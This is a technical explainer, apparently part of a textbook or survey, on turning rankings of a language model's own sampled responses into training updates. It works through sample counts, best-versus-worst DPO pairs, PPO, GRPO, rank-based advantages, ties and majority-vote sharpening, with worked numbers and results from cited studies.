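Training can reduce the variety of candidates. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which gives each response several scores, 45.4% of groups of three candidates from the untrained model contained at least two with different scores. After GRPO, 10.8% did. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 did not fully restore the variety. On one set of questions, it raised the score of the best of 30 candidates by about 0.02, which was still about 0.08 below the best from a policy trained to give varied answers. On another set, a higher temperature narrowed the gap between the two policies from 0.034 to 0.014. A setting that gives useful groups at the start of training may therefore give mostly ties later. Developers can watch for this by tracking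 the share of tied groups.

Developers can also vary the prompt or the way each response begins. RLSF starts each candidate with a different first token, and Co-RL gives one model a reworded problem. Developers can also add an instruction, such as a request for more detail, to the prompt for some candidates. Instructions can produce larger differences than changing the temperature, but the differences may be in style rather than quality. If developers assume that the more detailed candidates are better, the ranking will reflect that assumption.

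### How many candidates to sample

More candidates give a better chance of including a very good one, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best candidate is:

| Number of candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
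| 200 | 2.75 |

The expected worst score is as far below the mean as the expected best is above it. Adding 15 candidates to 5 raises the expected best score by about 0.7 standard deviations, while adding 150 to 50 raises it by 0.5. If the score is an imperfect measure of quality, the gain in quality will be smaller than the gain in score.

Experiments with GRPO show similar diminishing returns. *Search-E1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, with five candidates per question. Cutting the group to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, because groups of three often contained only successes or only failures. Increasing it to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and took 46% more computing time. *R³L* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 on five benchmarks and found eight a practical compromise.

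Returns diminish because of overlap between candidates as well as ties. *SALT* (2026) measured the change that each candidate would make to the model's weights. Many of these changes overlapped or cancelled out, even when the responses looked different, so the number of effectively independent changes levelled off as the groups grew.

*BEACON* (2025) uses the scores seen so far to decide when to stop sampling, instead of drawing a fixed number of samples. When used to build pairs for several rounds of DPO, it tended to need fewer samples in later rounds. The comparison method always drew 16 samples and paired the best with the worst. Both methods dropped prompts whose candidates all had the same score.

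### Pairing the best with the worst

GRPO can use every candidate, but DPO needs pairs. The most common choice is to pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one. A wide gap makes it less likely that the scores rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose half the variance in the scores comes from quality and half from random error. The scores then rank two random candidates correctly 75% of the time. If the two scores are 2.33 standard deviations apart, which is the average gap between the highest and lowest of five scores, the ranking is correct about 95% of the time.

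*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result for pairs chosen by a preference model. If the model's estimate of the probability that one response is better than another is never off by more than ε, then with enough candidates the best-and-worst pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 90% when ε is 0.05. This limit on the error must hold for every pair, but picking extremes from a large pool also picks the candidates that the model scores least accurately, so the error on those may be larger than usual.

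Pace and colleagues' method includes two filters that address this. One keeps only the pairs about which the preference model is most confident, and the other drops responses that the policy was unlikely to produce. They used the pairs, taken from 64 candidates per prompt, to improve reward models. Reward model accuracy rose by up to about 2.3%, at least as much as from adding a similar number of human labels. In the main experiments, the preference model that picked the pairs had been trained on human feedback, so the method still depended on human labels.

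### When more samples stop helping

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested best-and-worst selection with far more candidates than usual. They trained two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one an existing instruction-tuned model and the other a pre-trained model that they had fine-tuned on conversations. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained on one pair per prompt with DPO.

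Drawing more samples did not reliably improve results. As the number of samples grew, one Llama model's results fluctuated, and the other three models eventually got worse. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60, and 42.0% in an additional run with 400.

To find out why, the researchers took 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 training sets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies. The best pair was usually the response two standard deviations above the mean against the one two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pair gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses.

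A follow-up with 400 responses per prompt shows how much the rejected response mattered. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started at 23.8%:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
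| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | – |

Training worked best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the mean, but rejecting one that scored at the mean worked nearly as well when the chosen response had the highest score. Avoiding the lowest-scoring response seems to matter more than the rejected response's exact score. Pairs with similar scores gave the worst results, although none of the 84 policies in the main study performed worse than its starting model.

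Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss, which suggests that the policy could easily distinguish the two and had little left to learn. Their mathematical argument for overfitting is weaker, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which depends on the policy's probabilities. The lowest-scoring responses may also be a different kind of text. With 200 normally distributed scores, the lowest should be only about 0.75 standard deviations below the score that worked best, which seems too small a difference to lower performance by five or more points. Broken or off-topic responses at the bottom of the range would explain the drop better, though the study did not test this.

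Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response scoring two standard deviations below the mean, but on average it scores only about 1.16 standard deviations below. Judging by the table, this difference seems to hardly matter. With this recipe, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. Results also improved and then levelled off with a different reward model, Skywork.

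The gains are small for the amount of computing. Generating 200 samples for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts produces about 12 million responses. With 400 samples per prompt, the best result using the highest-scoring response was 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for the researchers' own run with five samples and 48.2% for an earlier team's run with five. The study also depends on human labels, because the training data for both ArmoRM and Skywork included human preferences. A cruder score might have more errors at the extremes, making the highest-scoring response a riskier choice.

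### Rejected responses from other models

A rejected response can also come from a different model. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO, using correct programs from GPT-4o as the chosen responses. Failed programs from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the trained model's own failures. When the researchers gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

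One possible reason is that a strong model's failures share most of their content with the correct answer, so they provide little contrast. But contrast alone was not enough, since gibberish of the same length helped little. Even failures paired with the wrong prompts and with their code shuffled worked better than gibberish. This fits the idea that the worst of 200 samples may be of little use for training if they are broken text.

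These experiments used unit tests to confirm that every chosen program was right and every rejected one was wrong. Without such tests, a developer who always rejects the smaller model's response is assuming that it is worse, and the policy may learn to tell the two models' styles apart.

### Two recipes from 2026

Two recent projects built preference pairs from four candidates per prompt and trained on them with DPO, but made nearly opposite choices about length. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters adapted to Cantonese.

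| Choice | LLM-jp-4 | CantoneseLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Four candidates at temperature 1.0 | Two with the plain prompt and two with a request for great detail, at temperature 0.7 |
| Judge | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Score | Helpfulness from 1 to 10, or safety from 1 to 5 | Weighted sum of three grades, the language of the reasoning, and two lengths |
| Pair | Highest against lowest | Highest eligible against lowest of the rest |
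| Condition on the chosen response | Helpfulness above 6, or safety above 3 | No reasoning in another language, and an overall grade of at least 3 if there is no reasoning |
| Smallest gap in score | 2 for helpfulness, 1 for safety | 1.0 |
| Length of final answers | Neither more than 1.5 times as long as the other | Chosen longer than rejected |
| Pairs for the smaller model | 154,561 | 12,204 |

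Suppose four summaries of the council's report get helpfulness grades of 8, 8, 7 and 4. The LLM-jp-4 recipe picks one of the two 8s at random and pairs it with the 4. If several candidates share the lowest grade, it can use up to two of them as rejected responses. If the chosen summary has 180 tokens and the rejected one has 110, the recipe drops the pair because the length ratio, 1.64, is too high. The CantoneseLLM length rule would keep this pair but drop it if the lengths were swapped.

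The minimum grade in LLM-jp-4 prevents training from rewarding the least bad of four poor responses, but it also removes the prompts on which the model is weakest and most needs training. The minimum gap removes ties and many differences that are probably noise, but it favours prompts that the model answers inconsistently over those it always answers moderately well.

The length limit in LLM-jp-4 only partly guards against a judge that favours long answers, because the chosen answer could still be up to 50% longer in every pair. The limit may also exclude pairs where length reflects quality, such as a full explanation paired with one that stops halfway. The published evaluations compare the finished models with other models, so they don't show how much any of these filters helped.

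After supervised fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model skipped its written reasoning in 64.5% of responses, so their score rewarded complete reasoning, reasoning in Cantonese, and length. Length may have counted for more than the weights suggest. The score includes 1.5 times the logarithm of the answer's length in characters. If this is the natural logarithm, without further scaling, doubling the length adds about 1.04, while one extra point on the judge's overall grade adds 0.75. Doubling the length would then be enough on its own to meet the minimum score gap.

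The request for detail was meant to produce better candidates, and the researchers initially labelled those candidates as positive. For the smaller model, however, the judge scored the plain prompt's response higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one higher on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. The detailed candidates did especially badly on complete reasoning, averaging 1.7 out of 5 against 3.0 for the plain ones. The instruction created variety, but labelling pairs by instruction alone would often have marked the worse response as positive, a mistake that scoring every candidate avoided.

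After training on the pairs, the smaller model wrote out its reasoning on all eight test prompts. Its average on a set of Cantonese and Hong Kong benchmarks rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of the points it had lost in supervised fine-tuning. The larger model gained 2.3 points.

But the models also learned to ignore requests for short answers. The benchmark asks for only the letter of the correct option. The share of responses that gave just a letter had already fallen from 99% to 70% during supervised fine-tuning, and it fell to 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues blame the pair selection, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions. The length bias was already visible in the training pairs. For the larger model, chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and rejected ones 880.

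## Turning a ranking into a change in the model's weights

Once the candidates are ranked, training has to make the policy more likely to write responses like the best ones. Take the four council summaries again, with scores of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.2 for D. For each candidate, the training software works out which small change to the model's weights would raise that candidate's log probability fastest. It multiplies each change by a number, adds the results and takes a small step in the resulting direction. A positive number makes the candidate more likely and a negative number makes it less likely.

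The training methods differ mainly in these numbers. The table gives them for the first update, rescaled so that A's number is always 1:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the top candidate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Which candidate came first |
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Which came first and last |
| DPO, all six pairs | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 | The order |
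| DPO, whole list | 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 | The order |
| GRPO on scores | 1 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −1 | The order and the relative gaps |
| GRPO on ranks | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 | The order |

A reward model followed by PPO is not in the table because that method updates the policy on new responses, not on these four.

### Fine-tuning on the top candidate

The simplest method treats A as if a person had written it for the model to imitate, and discards the other three. With π(A) for the probability that the policy gives to A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

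loss = −log π(A)

The size of A's lead makes no difference. A would count just as much if it had scored 0.61.

If the policy learned this perfectly, a single response from it would be as good as the best of four from the original policy. Let *u* be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. That response comes first among *n* only if the other *n* − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by

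n × uⁿ⁻¹

With four candidates, the best possible response becomes four times as likely and a median one half as likely. A response that beats only a quarter of the others becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The KL distance from the original policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64.

This formula is an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model has just two possible responses, each with a probability of one half, the true distance is 0.46 for *n* = 4 and never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the samples, as is usual for long texts. Beirami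 and colleagues also show that the best of *n* beats a single response from the original model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four candidates.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this training cannot take the policy beyond the best of *n* from the model that supplied the samples. Further rounds can take it beyond that limit. If the policy imitates perfectly, the best of four from a policy that already matches the best of four is the same as the best of 16 from the original. This takes eight samples per prompt across the two rounds, and the policy's distance from the original rises to about 1.84.

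### From a KL penalty to preference pairs

DPO also learns from the rejected candidates. Its loss follows from the goal that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already had, which is to maximise the average over the policy's responses of:

r(y) − β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here *r* is the score, π₀ is the fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

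π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

It multiplies each response's old probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the goal, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the four summaries were the only possible responses and the reference model gave each a probability of 25%. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives them 45%, 24%, 20% and 11%. With β = 0.1, which makes the penalty much weaker, A gets 94%.

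For a real model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by turning the formula round to express the score through the policy:

r(y) = β × log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that one item beats another:

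P(A beats D) = σ(r(A) − r(D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Replacing the scores with the policy's own probabilities gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β × log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β × log[π(D)/π₀(D)]

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, with β = 0.5. The margin rises to 0.69, the chance that A beats D becomes two-thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. The next update gives this pair less weight, because the weight is proportional to the chance of the wrong result, which is now one-third. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss needs no separate KL penalty because it already includes the reference model.

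The four candidates make six pairs. In the first update, every pair raises its chosen response and lowers its rejected one by the same amount:

| Pair | Score gap | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | +1 | −1 | | |
| A over C | 0.4 | +1 | | −1 | |
| A over D | 0.7 | +1 | | | −1 |
| B over C | 0.1 | | +1 | −1 | |
| B over D | 0.4 | | +1 | | −1 |
| C over D | 0.3 | | | +1 | −1 |
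| Total | | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

The size of the score gaps isn't used, so B's lead of 0.1 over C counts as much as A's lead of 0.7 over D. This is one reason developers often keep only the pair with the widest gap.

The loss also depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If A became half as likely and D one-eighth as likely, the loss would be the same as in the earlier example, even though the policy would write the better summary less often. A pair doesn't specify how much more likely A should become than D, and because the loss treats each verdict as certain, it keeps falling as the margin grows.

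### A reward model, then PPO

The older route uses the same pairs to train a separate network. The reward model's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied directly to its outputs:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(D))

The original scores of 0.9 and 0.2 are lost here too, and the reward model learns its own scale. Repeated, noisy verdicts can recover some information about how far apart two samples are. If a judge prefers A to B in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log 3, or about 1.1. If the judge always prefers A, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens.

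The policy then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from each score:

reward = r(y) − β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

If a new summary scores 1.2 and the policy is twice as likely to write it as the reference model is, the reward with β = 0.1 is 1.13. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward that the policy would normally get. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is called the advantage. PPO maximises

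min[ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage]

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and the clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit until the policy samples again.

A reward model is most useful when the original scoring function is slow or expensive, because it can learn from a limited set of rankings and then score any number of new responses. When the scoring function is a fast program, PPO can use its scores directly. Training a reward model adds work, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable one is difficult to train and that a poor one can greatly affect the policy. The extra work can still be worthwhile, as in the self-feedback study, where PPO did better than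 DPO.

### Losses for the whole list

Some methods learn from the full order at once. *RRHF* (2023) was an early one. It gives each candidate the average log probability of its tokens, *p*, and adds up the amounts by which lower-ranked candidates exceed higher-ranked ones:

ranking loss = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better))

Suppose the averages are −1.2 for A, −0.9 for B, −1.0 for C and −1.1 for D. The policy gives A the lowest likelihood, although A ranks first. A's average is 0.3 below B's, 0.2 below C's and 0.1 below D's, so the ranking loss is 0.6. B, C and D are already in the right order relative to each other and add nothing. A second term trains the policy to imitate A. Once the policy's order matches the ranking, the ranking loss is zero and only the imitation continues, whereas DPO would keep widening the margins.

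PRO (preference ranking optimisation), another method from 2023, treats a ranking as a series of choices: A from all four candidates, then B from the remaining three, then C from the last two. This is the same statistical model that recovered a judge's weights from its rankings in the work on written principles. DPO has a version of this kind too, as Rafailov and colleagues mention. With the policy still equal to the reference model, it gives the observed order a probability of

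1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24

The first update then changes the four candidates by 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. D falls by more than A rises because D was passed over three times and never chosen. With long lists, the method therefore mainly makes the worst candidate less likely, which is a drawback if that candidate is broken text from which the model can learn little.

The 2026 comparisons below mostly test variants of GRPO and include neither RRHF nor PRO, so it is unclear how well these list losses would work with current models.

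### GRPO on scores

GRPO needs neither pairs nor a value function. It starts from REINFORCE, a basic rule of reinforcement learning that multiplies each response's contribution to the update by its score. Subtracting a fixed baseline from all the scores leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one, but it makes individual updates less noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as REINFORCE with the group's average score as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

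advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

The average of the four scores is 0.55, so the differences are 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.25, gives advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Some software uses *n* − 1 instead of *n* to compute the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.21, 0.17, −0.17 and −1.21. The rest of the update works as in PPO, with the same clipping and usually a KL penalty.

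Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If A is the best summary but contains one invented decision, GRPO also reinforces the sentence containing it. The original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so a bad response is penalised less per token if it is longer. An advantage of −1.4 amounts to −0.014 per token in a 100-token response and −0.0035 in a 400-token one. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

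### Ranks instead of scores

The advantages depend on how far apart the scores are, which the scoring function may not measure well. Suppose it gives A 9.0 instead of 0.9, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The order has not changed, but the advantages from scores have:

| Candidate | Original score | From scores | From ranks | New score | From scores | From ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
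| A | 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 9.0 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.53 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −0.56 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.40 | −1.34 | 0.2 | −0.64 | −1.34 |

A's new score pulls the average up to 2.575, so B is now below average and training makes it less likely. B, C and D also become almost indistinguishable. Rank-based advantages use the same formula with 4, 3, 2 and 1 in place of the scores, so they are the same before and after the error.

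Ranking ignores how far ahead the top program is, which is a mistake if an extreme score is accurate. A program that earns ten times as many points as its rivals may have found a much better approach, but it gets the same rank as one that wins narrowly. The AtCoder experiments compensate for this slightly by giving the top program an extra reward.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested ranks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight candidates per prompt. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at ordering responses than at measuring the distance between them. Their method assigns

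advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

where *G* is the number of candidates, so the four summaries would get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

GPT-5 compared responses from models trained with GOPO and GRPO at the same stage of training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

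The use of ranks may not fully explain that speed. For groups of eight, GOPO's advantages have a mean square of 1.71, compared with roughly 1 for GRPO's, and they are also spaced differently. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's updates are larger and that the policy moves away from its reference model faster. A version of GRPO with equally large updates would have been a fairer comparison. The experiments also relied on human labels, because the reward models were trained on human preferences.

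*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) compared GOPO and GRPO on the same rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging its accuracy over seven maths benchmarks. When a process reward model supplied the scores, GOPO reached 37.1% and GRPO 36.4%. When the reward depended on matching the gold final answer, GRPO led by 37.4% to 36.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither method is clearly ahead. The second result is unsurprising, since a right-or-wrong score has only two levels to rank.

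Ranks limit the damage from extreme scores. Under GRPO, the largest possible advantage grows with group size, while under GOPO it stays at 2. Pronesti and colleagues' rank-based method, G3PO, made slightly larger updates than GRPO on average, but none was more than twice the median. GRPO's updates exceeded twice the median on 7% of steps, and the largest was almost five times the median. G3PO and GRPO also used different rewards, so this difference may not come from ranks alone.

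### When the differences are only noise

Ranks have the opposite problem when scores are close. If B and C had scored 0.56 and 0.54, their advantages from scores would be 0.04 and −0.04, so the update would hardly distinguish between them. Their advantages from ranks would still be 0.45 and −0.45. If the 0.02 gap is noise, ranking makes one of two equally good summaries more likely and the other less likely.

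GRPO has a similar weakness when all the scores in a group are close together. Scores of 0.553, 0.551, 0.549 and 0.547 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as ranks would give, because GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages would be between −0.003 and 0.003. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a given amount of noise, halving the variance of a prompt's scores doubles the minimum error in its update.

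*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) scored lists of recommendations by the share of respondents who had named a recommended item. If just one list in a group contained a named item, it got the same advantage whether one of 40 respondents had named that item or all 40 had. In one run, training with these scores broke down after about 850 steps, and the KL distance rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled list length, so the breakdown is a worst case.

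The evidence is mixed on the obvious remedy, leaving out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved performance when scores were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference for right-or-wrong maths rewards. In *RankBuffer*'s experiments, however, Dr. GRPO averaged 45.7 on the four benchmarks of open-ended requests, compared with 53.1 for GRPO, when both learned from separate judge grades. Dr. GRPO also treats length differently, and its smaller advantages may require a higher learning rate, so the division may not explain GRPO's higher score.

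RankBuffer's own evenly spaced rewards did better than either. But its judge had compared the candidates with ranked anchors, so better information from the judge may explain more of the gain than the use of ranks, since ranking unreliable grades doesn't make their order more reliable.

Judges' grades can be very unreliable. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had Qwen3-30B grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median agreement between the repeated rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.61. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs about 0.9.

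Their method turns each grade into a series of pass marks. If the four summaries had grades of 9, 6, 5 and 2, all four would pass at 2, the first three at 5, the first two at 6, and only A at 9. The method computes a separate set of advantages at each pass mark and adds them up, giving most weight to pass marks that about half the group reaches. If a judge grades B as 7 instead of 6, the result changes at only one pass mark. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 0.481 over three benchmarks, a small gain over GRPO's 0.469.

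If the developer can estimate how uncertain each score is, the update can take that into account. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, replace each score with a range. Every comparison between two candidates then gets the weight

λ / (h₁ + h₂ + λ)

where h₁ and h₂ are half the widths of the two ranges, and λ controls how much uncertainty matters. Suppose A's score could be off by 0.2, the others are exact and λ is 0.1. Comparisons with A then count for one-third as much as the rest. A's advantage (without division by the standard deviation) falls from 0.35 to 0.12, and B's rises from 0.05 to 0.10, because its loss to A has become less certain.

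Lee and colleagues report relative improvements of 5.2% on familiar tasks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones over the best competing method. However, they estimate the ranges from a small set of labelled examples, so the method isn't fully label-free.

### One batch of samples or fresh ones

DPO and fine-tuning on the top candidate usually work offline. The developer samples and scores all the candidates once, then trains on that fixed set. This suits slow scoring functions and lets the developer inspect the pairs before training. But the set becomes outdated as the policy changes. Once the policy has stopped writing summaries like D, for example, learning to avoid D is of little use, and the fixed set contains no examples of the policy's new mistakes. PPO and GRPO sample new responses throughout training, so the scoring function has to be fast enough not to hold up training.

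Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared an offline method with GRPO on counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used the same prompts, and a program checked each response against a gold answer, so the results are evidence about the training methods, not about label-free scores. The offline method sampled 192 responses per prompt at the start and trained the model to imitate all the correct ones. GRPO sampled eight per prompt at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for the offline method on each set of prompts and only one for GRPO, so that poor tuning of the offline method would not explain any lead for GRPO.

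| Training | Mixed prompts | Prompts the model sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Imitating correct responses, sampled once | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Imitating correct responses, three rounds | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 77.8% |

On the mixed prompts, where both methods sampled 19,200 responses in total, GRPO was 9.2 points ahead. Most of its gain came from hard problems, which contributed only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses available for imitation. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of 100 sampled problems, and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

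Fresh samples explain at least part of the difference. On the second set of prompts, sampling again from the updated policy in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points between the offline method and GRPO. The rest may come from GRPO's far more frequent sampling or from its use of incorrect responses, which the imitation method discarded, but the experiment can't separate the two. An offline method that also learns from rejected responses, such as DPO, might have come closer to GRPO.

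GRPO does not always outperform DPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two for training a model that writes plans for another system to carry out. That system completed 21% of its tasks with plans from the DPO model and 18% with plans from the GRPO model. The researchers suggest that choosing between plans is naturally a pairwise problem, but a three-point difference in one setting is weak evidence for that explanation.

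Offline DPO also remains common, and both of the 2026 recipes for Japanese and Cantonese models used it. A developer can get some of the benefit of fresh samples by running DPO in several rounds, as the self-rewarding experiments did.

### Ties and groups with equal scores

If B and C both score 0.55, they do not form a preference pair, and most developers drop them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether dropping ties wastes useful data. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with a metric that uses reference translations. They then formed one pair with the largest difference in score and another with the smallest, labelling the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Adding these near-tied pairs to DPO made translations worse at almost any given distance from the reference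 model, though it also kept the policy closer to that model.

Ties did less harm when the loss treated them as ties. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two models that allow for ties. In one, two equally good candidates tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. Pairs with a clear winner still widen the margin between the two responses, while tied pairs pull it towards zero. With this change, adding tied pairs did not make the model worse, and the policy still stayed closer to the reference model. A developer who mainly wants the highest score can therefore drop ties, but they may be worth keeping to limit how far the policy moves.

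GRPO on scores handles ties automatically, since equal scores give equal advantages, but a method based on ranks needs a rule for them. If B and C tied and software broke the tie at random, one would get a positive advantage and the other a negative one. Pronesti and colleagues instead give tied candidates their average rank, so B and C would share rank 2.5 and the four advantages would be 2, 0, 0 and −2.

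When all four scores are equal, each score equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the GRPO formula divides zero by zero. Implementations either set the advantages to zero, as Lee and colleagues do, or add a small constant to the divisor, which has the same effect. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples other prompts to fill the batch. Giving tied candidates their average rank also makes every advantage zero, but breaking the ties at random would produce a complete ranking with full-sized advantages, even though the scores don't differ.

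A second score can make tied groups useful. Pronesti and colleagues rank candidates first by whether the final answer is correct and then, among those with the same result, by a process reward model. This averaged 42.1% on the seven maths benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO on correctness alone and 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two scores. Their first score used gold answers, but an outside check such as unit tests could replace them, with a judge ordering the programs that pass. The strict priority makes errors in the first score more harmful, because a faulty program that passes the tests ranks above every program that fails them, however the judge scores them. If every candidate passes or every candidate fails, the judge alone determines the update.

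## Why an imperfect ranking can improve the model, and when it stops

When the ranking comes from a model's own samples, training adds no outside information about the right answer. A model that answers a maths problem 32 times and trains on its most common answer is learning to give an answer it could already produce. Yet models trained this way often improve almost as much as models trained on reference answers, at least for a while. Part of the improvement comes from making the most common answer to each problem even more common. The rest comes from training on many problems that all change the same weights.

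### Sharpening on a single problem

He and colleagues worked out what majority voting does under a KL penalty, where the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Voting scores are either 1 or 0, so if responses with the majority answer have a total probability of *p*, an ideal update raises it to:

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, one update raises the leading answer's share from 0.40 to 1.09 / 1.69, or 0.64. Repeating the update from the new policy each time raises it to 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts just behind at 0.35, the same three updates reduce the correct answer's share to 0.21, 0.10 and then 0.04.

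A theorem by He and colleagues extends this to the whole of training. If the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. The theorem's rate of convergence fits ideal updates better than real ones, which move the policy only part of the way. The share could also level off below 1 if each update raises it by less than the last. The relative probabilities of responses that reach the majority answer stay the same, so the vote doesn't favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess.

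This process, called sharpening, can still be useful. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, and each other answer less often, the most common answer among many samples is nearly always correct. Sharpening lets a single response match that accuracy.

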